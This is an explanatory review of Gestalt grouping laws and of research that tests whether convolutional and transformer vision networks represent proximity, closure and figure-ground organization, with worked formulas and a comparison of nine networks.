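# Gestalt grouping principles in the internal representations of vision networks

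## Perceptual grouping and the vision networks tested for it

Perceptual grouping is the tendency of people to see some parts of an image as belonging together and other parts as separate. In a grid of identical dots, for example, changing only the spacing can change the grouping. If each dot is closer to its neighbours on the left and right than to those above and below, people see rows. If the vertical gaps are smaller than the horizontal ones, they see columns. *On the Lawfulness of Grouping by Proximity* (Kubovy, Holcombe and Wagemans, 1998) opens with these two displays.

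The systematic study of such effects goes back to Max Wertheimer, a founder of the Berlin school of Gestalt psychology, which held that people perceive organised wholes first and do not assemble them from separate sensations. In *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, Wertheimer (1923) asked why a person shown the elements a, b, c, d and e sees them as abc/de and not as ab/cde. His simplest display was a row of dots with alternating gaps of 3 mm and 12 mm. People pair the dots separated by the small gap, and most cannot see the whole row paired the other way however hard they try. In another series he kept every second dot in place and moved the dots between them, so that two neighbouring gaps always totalled 22 mm. The dots pair one way with gaps of 2 and 20 mm and the other way with gaps of 20 and 2 mm, while the row looks uniform with gaps of 11 and 11 mm. The order of viewing also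 matters, because when the spacing changes step by step as the observer watches, the first pairing persists past the midpoint and then suddenly gives way.

### The grouping laws

A grouping law describes which elements of an image people see as belonging together. Proximity is the tendency of things that are near each other to group. Similarity is the tendency of like things to group. *Gestalt Perception* (Peterson, 2026) illustrates it with five evenly spaced dots, two blue and three green, which people see as a blue pair and a green trio. Common fate is the tendency of things that move together to group. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a leopard that can be invisible against mottled leaves but becomes visible as soon as it walks.

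Good continuation is the tendency to join fragments that lie along one smooth path. People see the letter X as two straight lines that cross, although two V shapes touching at their tips would form the same figure. Symmetry groups whole outlines, so two wavy lines that mirror each other look like the two sides of one object. Wertheimer used closure to mean that lines which enclose an area group with each other. The word now also covers the tendency to see an incomplete outline as a complete shape, such as a circle with a few gaps.

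Figure-ground organization is the division of an image into an object in front and a background behind it. The standard example is Edgar Rubin's black vase on a white background, whose two edges are also the profiles of two faces. Viewers see either the vase or the faces as the figure, and the remaining region looks shapeless and seems to continue behind the figure. Peterson lists four properties that make a region likely to become the figure: small area, enclosure by another region, symmetry, and convexity (an outline that bulges outward).

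Wertheimer also saw how one might measure these laws, by setting two of them against each other. If the colours of the dots favour one pairing and the gaps favour another, widening the small gaps must at some point hand the victory to colour. Later psychologists found that they could measure proximity on its own. Oyama (1961), whose work Wagemans and colleagues review, showed people rectangular grids of dots and recorded how long they saw rows and how long they saw columns. The ratio of the two times followed a power law,

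$$\frac{t_h}{t_v} = \left(\frac{d_h}{d_v}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2.89,$$

where $t_h$ and $t_v$ are the times for the horizontal and vertical groupings and $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the corresponding distances between dots. Doubling the horizontal distance therefore cuts the relative time for rows by a factor of about seven. Kubovy and colleagues flashed many kinds of dot grid for 300 milliseconds each and found that only the ratio of the distances mattered. The overall shape and symmetry of the grid made no difference. Kubovy and van den Berg (2008) then varied the contrast of the dots as well, and the effects of proximity and similarity simply added up when expressed as log odds. So for these two laws, in this kind of display, there is a fairly exact human standard to compare a machine with. For symmetry or closure there is nothing so neat.

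### Whether the laws are innate or learned

Wertheimer accepted that habit sometimes determines grouping, but denied that it was the source of the other laws. Habit leads a reader to take "314 cm" as a number followed by a unit, and not to split it after the 31. The obvious alternative is that practice explains all the laws, since people live among straight lines, right angles and evenly printed words, and perhaps they group new displays the way they have learned to group old ones.

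One of his arguments concerned right angles. A child grows up surrounded by tables and windows, but a table top casts a right angle on the retina only when it faces the eye squarely, which seldom happens. The child has often perceived right angles, but that perception is what needs to be explained. Another argument used a figure made of a W joined to an M directly below it. Every reader has seen both letters many thousands of times, yet people ordinarily see a winding line between two curved uprights instead of the letters.

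The W and M figure demonstrates well that good continuation can override familiarity with particular shapes, but it is weaker evidence that good continuation is unlearned. A reader has seen many Ws but far more edges that continue smoothly, and could have learned that edges tend to do this without ever having seen this particular winding line.

The Berlin school explained grouping physically. Wolfgang Köhler, Wertheimer's colleague, proposed that electrical fields in the visual part of the brain settle into a stable and simple state, much as currents do in a conductor. Lashley, Chow and Semmes (1951) put metal strips and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, which should have short-circuited any such field, but the monkeys could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. The result discredited Köhler's mechanism but didn't settle whether grouping is learned. According to Wagemans and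 colleagues, the school was less opposed to learning than its reputation suggests. It insisted that the laws operated independently of experience, but didn't claim that all of them were innate or that learning never played a part.

Studies of infants give mixed evidence on whether the grouping laws are innate. According to the same review, newborns group by similarity of lightness, and infants of three to four months group by proximity and good continuation. Similarity of form has an effect only at six to seven months, and three-month-olds appear to be completely insensitive to closure. The ability to group contours keeps improving into the late teens. Early appearance does not prove that a law is innate, since a three-month-old has already had three months of visual experience, but the spread of ages makes a single origin for all the laws seem unlikely. Peterson points out that the Gestalt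 psychologists ruled out memory without testing it, and reports later evidence that adults' memories of known objects influence which region they see as the figure. Familiarity is one of several factors in this choice, and not the dominant one.

### Grouping laws and the statistics of natural scenes

If the Gestalt laws are learned, they must be learned from regularities in the world. *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors* (Brunswik and Kamiya, 1953) reports an early measurement of such regularities. Egon Brunswik thought of perception as the use of cues that vary in reliability, and he wanted to know how reliably nearness indicates that two lines belong to the same object.

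In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) describes how he and Kamiya took seven stills from a motion picture and marked all 892 pairs of neighbouring straight lines that were parallel to within five degrees. For each pair, they measured the separation on the page and noted what lay between the lines. In 334 pairs, the lines were the edges of a single solid object, such as a tree trunk or the crown of a hat. In 171 pairs, they bounded a gap between objects, such as a doorway. The rest belonged to ornamental stripes, shadows and partly covered objects. The typical separation was 1.2 mm for the edges of one object and 2.8 mm for gaps.

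The correlation between nearness and belonging to one object was 0.34 when they compared only objects with gaps, and 0.12 when they counted every pair. Both correlations are statistically reliable but small, with nearness accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation in the first case and little more than 1 per cent in the second. Much of the drop comes from narrow shadows that run alongside the edges of objects, and Brunswik conceded that strong studio lighting may have made these too common in his sample. He also reported preliminary evidence that symmetry and closedness were better cues than nearness.

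Half a century later, researchers could use computers to locate edges. Geisler, Perry, Super and Gallogly (2001) measured the relative positions and orientations of pairs of short edge elements on the boundary of the same object. According to Wagemans and colleagues, the geometry they found corresponds fairly closely to what people accept as a good continuation, and people combine nearness and alignment in roughly the way that would be best given the measured statistics.

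Elder and Goldberg (2002), in *Ecological Statistics of Gestalt Laws for the Perceptual Organization of Contours*, asked people to trace the contours they saw in photographs of natural scenes. A program converted each tracing into a chain of short edge elements, and Elder and Goldberg compared successive elements in a chain with pairs picked at random from the image. The distances between successive elements followed a power law with an exponent of 2.92, close to the 2.89 that Oyama had obtained from people looking at dots. They also calculated how much each cue reduces uncertainty about whether two elements are adjacent on a contour. Proximity reduced it by about 75 per cent, and good continuation and similarity by about 10 per cent each.

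The match between 2.92 and 2.89 is striking, but it depends on which edges one counts. Sigman, Cecchi, Gilbert and Magnasco (2001) measured correlations between aligned edges anywhere in an image, whether or not they lay on the same contour, and got an exponent of only 0.6. Counting only neighbours on a contour seems right for a question about contours. But the study that did so relied on people to identify the contours, using the very grouping abilities whose basis was in question. Some circularity is hard to avoid, and it also affects the work of Burge, Fowlkes and Banks. In a large set of hand-annotated photographs, they found that the figure side of a contour is more often the convex one, and that for horizontal contours the lower region is more often the figure.

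Still, these measurements agree that natural images contain regularities that the grouping laws fit. Evolution could have built this fit into the visual system, or each person could learn it by looking. Brunswik wrote that his correlations showed only that a basis for learning was available. He added that it would count against him if a configuration had the same organising effect on creatures in whose surroundings it has no validity as a cue. That is difficult to test on people, because nobody can control everything a person has ever seen. With an artificial network, a researcher can choose the training images and can also examine the network before any training.

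### How the networks work and what they learn to do

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers a layer computes for an image are its activations, and they are called the layer's representation when treated as a description of that image. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers used in these computations, in many small steps until the output suits some task.

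In a convolutional network, each computation is local. A filter, a small set of weights covering perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, slides across the image and produces one number at every position. The next layer does the same to the output of the first. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its value, and it widens with depth. With 3 by 3 filters, it is 3 pixels across after one layer, 5 after two, and 7 after three, and it grows faster if the network shrinks the grid along the way. Two dots 40 pixels apart therefore cannot jointly affect any unit in the first few layers. Because this design favors nearby elements before any training, it complicates any claim that such a network has learned proximity from images.

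A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. It represents each patch as a list of several hundred numbers, called the patch embedding, which also encodes the patch's position. Every layer updates these embeddings using attention heads. An attention head computes a learned match score between each patch and every other patch, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes information between patches in proportion to those weights. Even opposite corners of the image can therefore exchange information in the first layer. Any preference for nearby patches comes mostly from training.

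Four kinds of training recur in the studies of grouping.

- In classification, the network learns to name the main object in a photograph from a fixed list, usually the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection.
- In self-distillation, the method of DINO (a family of models from Meta), there are no labels. Two copies of a network receive different crops of one photograph, and one copy learns to produce the same output as the other, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first copy's.
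- In image-text matching, the method of OpenAI's CLIP, one network processes images and another processes captions. Training pulls the vector for an image towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions.
- In masked reconstruction, the network sees an image with some patches missing and has to fill them in. A masked autoencoder (MAE) typically loses three quarters of the patches and predicts their pixels, while Microsoft's BEiT predicts a code for each missing patch from a fixed visual vocabulary.

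Training and architecture can vary independently. CLIP, for instance, exists both as a convolutional network and as a transformer.

Researchers test whether a network treats two things as alike by comparing their activation vectors, $u$ and $v$. Cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, depends only on the angle between the vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Euclidean distance, $\lVert u - v \rVert$, is the straight-line distance between their end points, so it also depends on their lengths.

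None of these four kinds of training explicitly teaches the network which parts of an image belong together, but the network might still learn to group them if grouping helps with its task. For example, a network that joined the two visible ends of a branch behind a post could more easily fill in the missing patch between them. Photographs contain the regularities that Brunswik, Geisler and Elder measured, which a network could use, and researchers have already claimed that learning from natural images is sufficient for closure. But a network might also recognise a leopard from a few square centimetres of spots, without needing to work out where the leopard ends.

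## What it takes to say that a network has a grouping law

Because a network can recognise a leopard by its spots alone, correct answers are weak evidence of grouping. When researchers credit a network with proximity or closure, they may be making any of four claims:

- The network's answers match people's, including their mistakes and their uncertainty.
- Distances between its activations follow the law. If grouping makes two images easier for people to tell apart, for instance, the network's activations for those images also lie further apart.
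- A probe can decode the grouping. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen activations, here to report which elements belong together.
- The network uses the grouping, so that changing it inside the network changes the output.

### How the claims come apart

A network can give the same answers as people while using a different process. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) describes a 2018 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a network to sort rectangles by shape. The network then sorted illusory rectangles correctly, but the researchers found no evidence that it used the information people use.

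Biscione and Bowers' experiments show that a network's inner layers can behave differently from its output layer. They started with two images that each contained a single dot, in different places, and added an identical second dot to both. The second dot alone doesn't distinguish the images, but people tell the new pair apart faster because the spacing between the dots differs. In most of the convolutional networks trained to classify, the added dot also pushed the two images further apart at the output layer, but it brought them closer together in the middle layers. A test of the output alone would therefore find a human-like effect of proximity and miss the reverse effect in the middle layers.

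Because the two-dot comparison concerns whole images, a network could pass it at every layer and still not represent which dots in a display of twenty go together. There may then be no grouping for a probe to decode, even where the distances are right.

A network may also not use the information that can be decoded from it. For example, a network trained to name animals might record which patches share an outline along some direction in its activations, while the weights that produce the name ignore that direction. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the network and see how its output changes. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) hid the notch of a dart-shaped figure from BEiT, which tended to fill it in and complete a solid triangle. When they scaled one attention head in the first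 layer down to 0.3 of its normal strength, the predictions moved towards restoring the notch. This is good evidence that the head contributes to the preference for convex shapes, but it would be stronger with a comparison between heads, since they tried scaling several and present results for only one. The experiment also does not measure whether BEiT's preference is as strong as a person's, so showing that a network uses grouping information does not guarantee that its answers match people's.

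### The distance law for dot lattices

A single display is an easy test to pass. *The Gestalt Computational Model by Persistent Homology* (2024) describes a clustering procedure that links dots within some distance of each other and chooses that distance based on how the clusters merge as the distance increases. Given a standard proximity display, the procedure finds the four columns people see, with no training on images. A quantitative law is a harder test because it also predicts how often people will see the less likely grouping and which factors should make no difference.

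The best law available concerns dot lattices, regular grids in which the same small parallelogram of dots repeats in every direction. People can see a lattice as strips running along either side of the parallelogram or along either diagonal. Call the four distances between neighbouring dots $|a|$, $|b|$, $|c|$ and $|d|$, from shortest to longest. Kubovy and Wagemans (1995), in *Grouping by Proximity and Multistability in Dot Lattices*, proposed that dots attract each other with a strength that decays exponentially with distance. The odds of seeing strips along $b$ instead of $a$ are then

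$$\frac{p(b)}{p(a)} = e^{-\alpha(|b|/|a| - 1)},$$

with the same formula for $c$ and $d$, and the four probabilities add up to one. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sensitive an observer is to proximity.

Suppose $\alpha = 3$ and $b$ is 1.2 times as long as $a$. The odds are then $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, so the observer sees strips along $b$ roughly once for every two times along $a$. Real observers are more sensitive. Kubovy and colleagues give 6.6 as a representative value for the seven people in the 1995 experiment, which lowers the odds to 0.27. If the lattice is rectangular, both diagonals are about 1.56 times as long as $a$, and the law predicts that such a person will see strips along $a$ on 76 per cent of trials, along $b$ on 20 per cent, and along each diagonal on about 2 per cent. If $b$ is instead 1.5 times as long as $a$, the odds fall to 0.04. For each observer, the model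 accounted for between 92 and 99 per cent of the variance, across sixteen lattices, in how often that person saw strips along the shortest direction.

The exponential form is uncertain. Over the range Kubovy and Wagemans tested, a power function with an exponent of 7.33 is practically indistinguishable from an exponential with $\alpha = 6.6$. Oyama found a much smaller exponent, 2.89, probably because the tasks differed. Oyama's observers watched one grid for two minutes as their perception switched back and forth, while Kubovy and Wagemans recorded the first impression from a brief flash. Oyama's figure is close to the 2.92 that Elder and Goldberg measured in photographs, but this agreement is less impressive because it depends on which human experiment one chooses. It would therefore mean little if a network reproduced a particular constant.

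The more useful predictions are about which changes leave the odds the same. In a further experiment, Kubovy and colleagues showed ten students the same five lattices at three densities, with shortest gaps of 40, 60 and 90 pixels. The odds did not change reliably, as one would expect if only the ratio of the distances matters. The researchers also moved every second dot along one direction to form pairs, with a small gap within each pair and a large gap between pairs. Grouping then depended on the ratio between the large gap, rather than the average gap, and the gap in the other direction, as if each pair had become a single dot. This ratio explained 92 per cent of the variance in the log odds. A system could match the first impression of rows or columns in many ways, but it would need something closer to human grouping to treat pairs as units.

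No study appears to have tested a trained vision network against this law. Biscione and Bowers scattered their dots at random and did not vary the ratio of two competing gaps. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested similarity and closure in 45 models and left proximity for later. A researcher could test the law without much difficulty by showing a network lattices with many gap ratios, training a readout to choose among the four directions at one density, and checking whether the same readout gives the same odds at other densities.

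### Rival explanations

Several things other than grouping can produce a positive result. The first is pixels that the images share. If two black images each contain one white dot, in different places, the cosine similarity between their vectors of pixel values is 0. Adding the same third dot to both raises it to 0.5, because the images now share half their white pixels, while the Euclidean distance doesn't change. By the cosine measure, the added dot makes the images harder to tell apart before any network has processed them. Biscione and Bowers found that their effects shrank under cosine similarity and sometimes reversed, and shared pixels may be part of the reason. They prefer Euclidean distance because the lengths of activation vectors affect later computations. For any measure, the same calculation on the raw pixels gives the baseline.

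Activations also tend to vary smoothly across an image, because neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields and most surfaces in photographs change gradually. Similarity between two positions therefore falls with distance whether or not the network groups anything, which would look much like grouping by proximity. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the gap between dots fixed in one direction and changing it in the other. If the network groups by proximity, dots 50 pixels apart should form strips when the other gap is 75 pixels and almost never when it is 33, whereas the similarity produced by smoothness depends only on the 50-pixel gap. Probe results on image patches need similar care, since adjacent patches usually belong to the same object.

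Familiarity with certain shapes could also explain the effect. In some of Biscione and Bowers' more complex displays, added lines turned a diagonal line into a triangle, and a network trained on photographs may be good at recognizing triangles. They redrew two of these displays so that the added lines no longer produced a familiar shape. Every network they retested except SimCLR still showed the effect on both. Familiarity with the whole triangle is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the networks could still have learned to respond to corners or enclosed areas.

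A trained probe can compute a grouping that the network itself does not. Suppose a layer records only the horizontal and vertical gaps in a dot grid. A linear probe can subtract one from the other and correctly report rows or columns every time, but the comparison that decides the grouping happens in the probe. Athreya and Malladi argue that probes this simple cannot introduce organisation that is absent from the representation. That is right in the sense that the layer contains the information, but so do the pixels. Training identical probes on the pixels and on an untrained copy of the network shows how much the trained layers have added.

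The locality of convolution can produce grouping by proximity without any training, and even untrained networks show weak closure. The obvious check is to compare a network before and after training, and a more drastic one is to use scrambled images. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) studies convolutional networks on images whose pixels have been randomly permuted. If every training image undergoes the same permutation, neighbouring positions on the grid no longer have any special relation to each other. A network that still grouped them could only have got this from its design.

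Negative results also have alternative explanations. A network trained on photographs might fail to group dots because it barely responds to them. Biscione and Bowers checked this by adding one dot to a noisy background, which clearly changed the activations from the middle layers onwards in nearly all the networks.

### An untrained blur

A blur filter is a useful test of these definitions. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, without any training. Given a grid whose horizontal gaps are small, the filter smears each row into a bar and leaves dark bands between the rows. A simple program that looked for bars would report rows, as people do. Removing the blur would change the report, so by a loose standard the system uses its grouping.

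The distance law shows what is missing. Let the strength of grouping between two dots be the overlap of their blurred images, measured by cosine similarity. For small dots a distance $v$ apart and a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, the overlap is $e^{-v^2/4\sigma^2}$, which gives

$$\frac{p(b)}{p(a)} = e^{-(|b|^2 - |a|^2)/4\sigma^2}.$$

With a blur width of 11.6 pixels and gaps of 40 and 48 pixels, the odds are 0.27, the same as for the representative human observer. Enlarging the lattice so that the gaps are 60 and 72 pixels lowers the blur's odds to 0.05, and gaps of 90 and 108 pixels lower them to about 0.001, while the human odds do not change. The blur favours nearer elements, but its preference depends on absolute distance, so it does not have the law of proximity that people have.

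One could repair the system by adding blurs of many widths and a rule that matches the width to the smallest gap in the display. The odds would then be the same at every scale and close to the human curve. It seems reasonable to say that the repaired system has the law, at least for plain lattices, even though it has learned nothing. So a test of the trained network alone can show whether it has a grouping law, but not whether it learned the law from images.

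### Grouping information that the output ignores

The opposite case is a network whose activations contain the grouping but whose output does not reflect it. Athreya and Malladi report what looks like an example. They tested whether models agreed with people about which of three coloured marks was the odd one out. For DINOv2, an image encoder that produces activations but no text, they took the two marks with the most similar activations as the pair, and the remaining mark matched people's choice on 70 per cent of the trials. They also asked seven vision-language models with public weights, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model and answer in words. A model that always named the same position would score 35 per cent. Only three of the seven did better, and the best reached about 45 per cent. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the organisation in the encoders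 reaches the answers.

The conclusion may be right, but the comparison is indirect. The encoders measured were only related to the ones inside the vision-language models. Each encoder also received the three marks as separate images, while the vision-language models had to find them in one numbered picture. Several of the smaller models named the same position almost every time, which suggests that they may not have followed the question. A direct test would decode the grouping from a model's own encoder, then alter that information and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stayed the same, that would suggest the model doesn't use the information, but it might instead be using a second copy held elsewhere.

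If the network doesn't use the information, it seems right to say that its representation contains the grouping but that the network doesn't group by it when it answers. Biscione and Bowers defend their Euclidean measure partly by arguing that later layers could use the information if someone added them. That is a fair argument about what the activations contain, but it doesn't show that the existing network uses that information. A network might also use the grouping for one output but not another. For example, the same encoder might feed one set of layers that names objects and another that outlines them, and only the outlines might depend on the grouping.

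## Closure in incomplete shapes and illusory contours

Some studies report that convolutional networks have closure, others that they lack it, and others that only some networks have it. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different figures and measures. Some show a network an outline with pieces missing, such as the three corners of a triangle without the middles of its sides. Others use Kanizsa figures, in which black discs, each with a wedge cut out, mark the corners of a triangle or square that isn't drawn. People see a bright shape whose edges cross the blank space between the discs. Psychologists call this modal completion, because the observer sees the added edges. In amodal completion, the observer perceives an object as continuing behind whatever hides it but doesn't see the hidden part.

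### Pixel noise and the fat and thin squares

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, used a Kanizsa square with curved sides. Turning the corner discs slightly makes the vertical sides seem to bulge outwards (a "fat" square) or bend inwards (a "thin" one). They tested AlexNet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. They replaced its final layer with a single unit, kept the other learned weights fixed, and trained the unit on 22,000 images to separate fat squares from thin ones. In every training image real curves joined the discs, so the unit could learn to use the space between them. The network misclassified 2.7 per cent of 2,128 new images of the same kind.

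To find out which pixels the decision depended on, Baker and colleagues added random noise to the test figures and adjusted the contrast until the network was right about three-quarters of the time. The noise sometimes happens to look a little like the side of a fat square. If the network then answers "fat" more often, the pixels along that side must influence its decision. Correlating the noise at each pixel with the network's response over 100,000 trials gives a map of the influential pixels, a version of what psychologists call a classification image. In a preliminary experiment with plain wire outlines, the influential pixels lay along the curved sides, as expected.

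When the test figures had real curves between the discs, both the discs and the curves influenced the network's decision. Without the curves, the discs still influenced it, but the space between them had no visible effect. The network was apparently judging fat and thin from the angle of each disc. Gold, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2000) had used the same method on people, whose decisions did depend on the blank region where they see the illusory edge. These people saw each figure for only half a second. Baker and colleagues concede that with unlimited time the participants might have relied on the discs too, but consider this unlikely.

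Another concern is that the method assumes a roughly linear decision. A strictly linear classifier would have produced the same map in both conditions, because its response to a noise pixel would not depend on the rest of the figure, but this network produced two different maps. Perhaps pixels in the gap affect it only when they can strengthen or weaken a faint contour that is already there. The network would still differ from people, for whom those pixels matter even though nothing is drawn there.

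Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, replied that the title of Baker's paper was too strong. They argue that the noise method shows which image features matter, but that an illusory contour should appear in the internal representation, where it need not look like a picture. They cite recordings from monkeys in which a later visual area of the cortex responded to illusory contours but the first did not. Researchers can read such representations directly in a network, rather than inferring them from behaviour as they must with people.

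This is a fair point about the noise method, but the method has the same limitation when applied to people, and in people it does detect an influence from the gap. Kim and colleagues accept that the difference in behaviour is real and that their own model most likely could not explain it. They also changed their minds about what they had tested. In the preprint, they describe their figures as a minimal Kanizsa triangle and their subject as modal completion. In the 2021 journal version, they use the same figures but call closure a form of amodal completion, and say that Baker's experiment does not bear directly on theirs.

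### Measuring closure inside a network

Kim and colleagues used three kinds of line drawing, each 150 by 150 pixels. A complete triangle has sides of 116 pixels. An aligned image keeps only the three corners of such a triangle. In a disordered image the corners stay in place, but each has been rotated, so that their lines no longer point at one another. The measure of closure is

$$C = \text{sim}(\text{aligned}, \text{complete}) - \text{sim}(\text{disordered}, \text{complete}),$$

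where "sim" is the cosine similarity between the network's activation vectors for the two images.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three units, with activations of (0, 3, 4) for the complete triangle, (0, 4, 3) for the aligned corners and (3, 0, 4) for the disordered ones. Each vector has length 5. The similarity between aligned and complete is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the similarity between disordered and complete is 16/25 = 0.64, so $C$ = 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32. A value of 0 means the aligned corners are no more similar to the complete triangle than the disordered ones are. $C$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the aligned corners have the same direction in activation space as the complete triangle and the disordered corners are orthogonal to it.

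The drawings varied in eight orientations, two positions and two background colours, which gives 32 complete triangles. In the incomplete triangles, the lines forming the corners had one of six lengths, from 3 pixels (95 per cent of each side missing) to 29 pixels (50 per cent missing), which gives 192 aligned images. The disordered corners also had four possible rotations, which adds 768 images and brings the total to 992. Kim and colleagues matched each disordered image with an aligned and a complete one, and averaged $C$ over the 768 triples.

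Shared pixels could again produce a false positive, because a complete triangle contains all the pixels of its aligned corners but few from its disordered corners. Kim and colleagues therefore always compared both sets of corners with a complete triangle at a different orientation. The angles of the short lines don't distinguish the two sets either, because rotating every corner by 72 degrees still leaves lines at three angles 60 degrees apart, as in a complete triangle.

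The main network was Inception, a large convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. In its second-to-last layer, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers, $C$ rose steadily as the lines at the corners got longer. Human performance on closure tasks also changes gradually with the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues interpreted this rise as the signature of closure after checking it on two small networks trained only on these drawings. $C$ rose with line length in the network that had learned to give complete and aligned images the same answer and disordered images a different one, but stayed flat in the network that had learned to report the background colour.

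The rise in $C$ is weaker evidence for filling in than it looks. If the lines at each corner grew to 58 pixels, they would meet and the aligned image would be a complete triangle. Any representation that changes smoothly with the image and separates triangles from disordered corners must therefore produce a $C$ that rises towards that point, even if it responds only to lines that are in the image. Filling in makes the more specific prediction that $C$ should get close to its final value while a large gap remains. Extending the curve past 29 pixels could test this.

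Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, raise a related objection. The aligned corners might resemble a triangle to the network only because each is correctly oriented, and the network might represent nothing between them. Research on photographs of objects makes this plausible. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, concluded that classification networks can use some local features of shape but are insensitive to an object's overall shape. A network that responded to "a corner near the top, pointing up" and "a corner near the left, pointing left" would represent aligned corners as similar to a triangle without joining them. Kim and colleagues' measure shows that the arrangement of the corners affects the network's representation, but it doesn't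 show whether the network represents the triangle's sides.

### Which conditions produce the effect

Kim and colleagues then changed the network or its training, one thing at a time. Inception trained on 1.2 million images of white noise, sorted into arbitrary classes, had a $C$ of 0 at every line length. It also showed no closure when trained on photographs with scrambled pixels. When trained on real photographs with randomly assigned labels, it showed a much weaker effect than normal, though still reliably above 0. The untrained network also showed a weak effect. A small network with three convolutional layers, trained to separate only three categories, gave the same pattern of results. Neither network showed closure when trained on a single example per category.

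They concluded that closure arises from the combination of natural images, meaningful categories and convolution, and suggested that adaptation to the statistics of the environment might be the single law behind all the Gestalt laws. On this account, which bears on the old dispute about innateness, a system would not need to have closure built in or to learn it directly.

There is good evidence that training on photographs strengthens the effect. The most direct evidence is the comparison with the untrained network, which differs only in its training. The $C$ values of 0 are harder to interpret. A network that has seen only noise may barely distinguish one line drawing from another. Both similarities would then be nearly equal and $C$ would be 0, regardless of how the network treats shapes it can detect.

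The random-label result is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining closure to structure in the images, which the network might extract to memorise them. But the untrained network also showed some closure, so part of what remained may never have been learned. In their supplement, they report that the effect drops as soon as training on random labels begins and stays close to 0. It vanished in the network trained on white noise, which suggests that training on photographs at least preserves some closure that training on noise removes.

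Most of the effect depended on correct labels, whatever explains the remainder. People chose the label categories and framed the photographs, so the network did not adapt only to natural scenes. Training without labels would be a better test than random labels of whether images alone could produce strong closure. Kim and colleagues considered that experiment but decided that changing the labels gave a cleaner comparison.

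The evidence that convolution matters for closure comes from a comparison with fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from the whole layer below. These networks were trained on three ImageNet categories to the same accuracy as small convolutional networks, but they did not show closure consistently across line lengths. However, the complete triangle in each triple differs from the fragments in orientation and often in position. Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, which helps a network treat a shifted shape as the same shape. A fully connected network might fail to match even two complete triangles that differ in these ways, so its failure on fragments may have nothing to do with the gaps.

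In Inception, the last eleven layers all showed some closure, which was weakest in the earliest of them, strongest in the middle group, and slightly weaker again near the output. In the small network only the second-to-last layer showed it, as expected if the units need information from all three corners. More surprisingly, closure in Inception's upper layers peaked after about 20 of the 120 passes through the photographs and then declined somewhat, while classification was still improving. Kim and colleagues suspect that the network discards information about shape that it doesn't need for naming objects. If so, closure may be a by-product of early learning and the trained network may hardly rely on it for classification, though nobody has shown this by altering the representation and checking the output.

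### Nine networks and two measures

Other architectures trained on the same photographs do not all behave like Inception. In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on nine convolutional networks trained to classify. They enlarged the canvas to 300 by 300 pixels because some of the disordered corners would have run off the original one. There, a corner of the triangle could lie within 8 pixels of the border, so longer lines turned outwards would have lost more of their length. This could have affected the results, because only the disordered images would have been cropped. $C$ still rose for Inception on the larger canvas.

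Four other networks (VGG16, EfficientNet B0, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet V2) showed a similar rise. In all five, $C$ increased by more than 0.003 per pixel of line, or roughly 0.08 or more over the range from 3 to 29 pixels. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 also had statistically reliable increases, but of only about 0.01 and 0.02 over the same range. ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 had no statistically reliable increase. All nine were convolutional networks trained on natural images with meaningful labels, so these conditions are not sufficient for closure, at least as Kim and colleagues measured it.

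Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the exceptions come from the design of the networks or from the measure, but their next experiment suggests the measure. They began with two images, each with two opposite pieces of a square, and turned some pieces differently in one image than in the other. They then added the same two further pieces to both images, so that all four pieces lined up as a square in one image but not in the other. As Biscione and Bowers did with their added dot, they tested whether this moved the two images further apart, relative to their original distance. This relative change is a configural effect, and they counted a value above 0 as closure.

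ResNet-50 and MobileNet were among the best on this test. With line fragments, their effects reached 0.38 and 0.41 when the gaps were smallest, on a scale from −1 to 1, and DenseNet's reached 0.46. SqueezeNet had shown a clear effect on the triangles, but its effect here was below 0 throughout. The table shows the results of both experiments and of their Kanizsa versions, in which notched discs replaced the line fragments.

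| Network | Triangle corners, similarity | Kanizsa triangles, similarity | Square fragments, configural | Kanizsa squares, configural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | clear | small | yes | yes, very small |
| EfficientNet B0 | clear | small | yes | no |
| Inception V3 | clear | none | yes | no |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | clear | small | no | no |
| ShuffleNet V2 | clear | very small | yes | no |
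| AlexNet | very small | none | yes | yes |
| DenseNet-121 | very small | very small | yes | yes |
| ResNet-50 | none | none | yes | yes |
| MobileNet V3 | none | very small | yes | yes |

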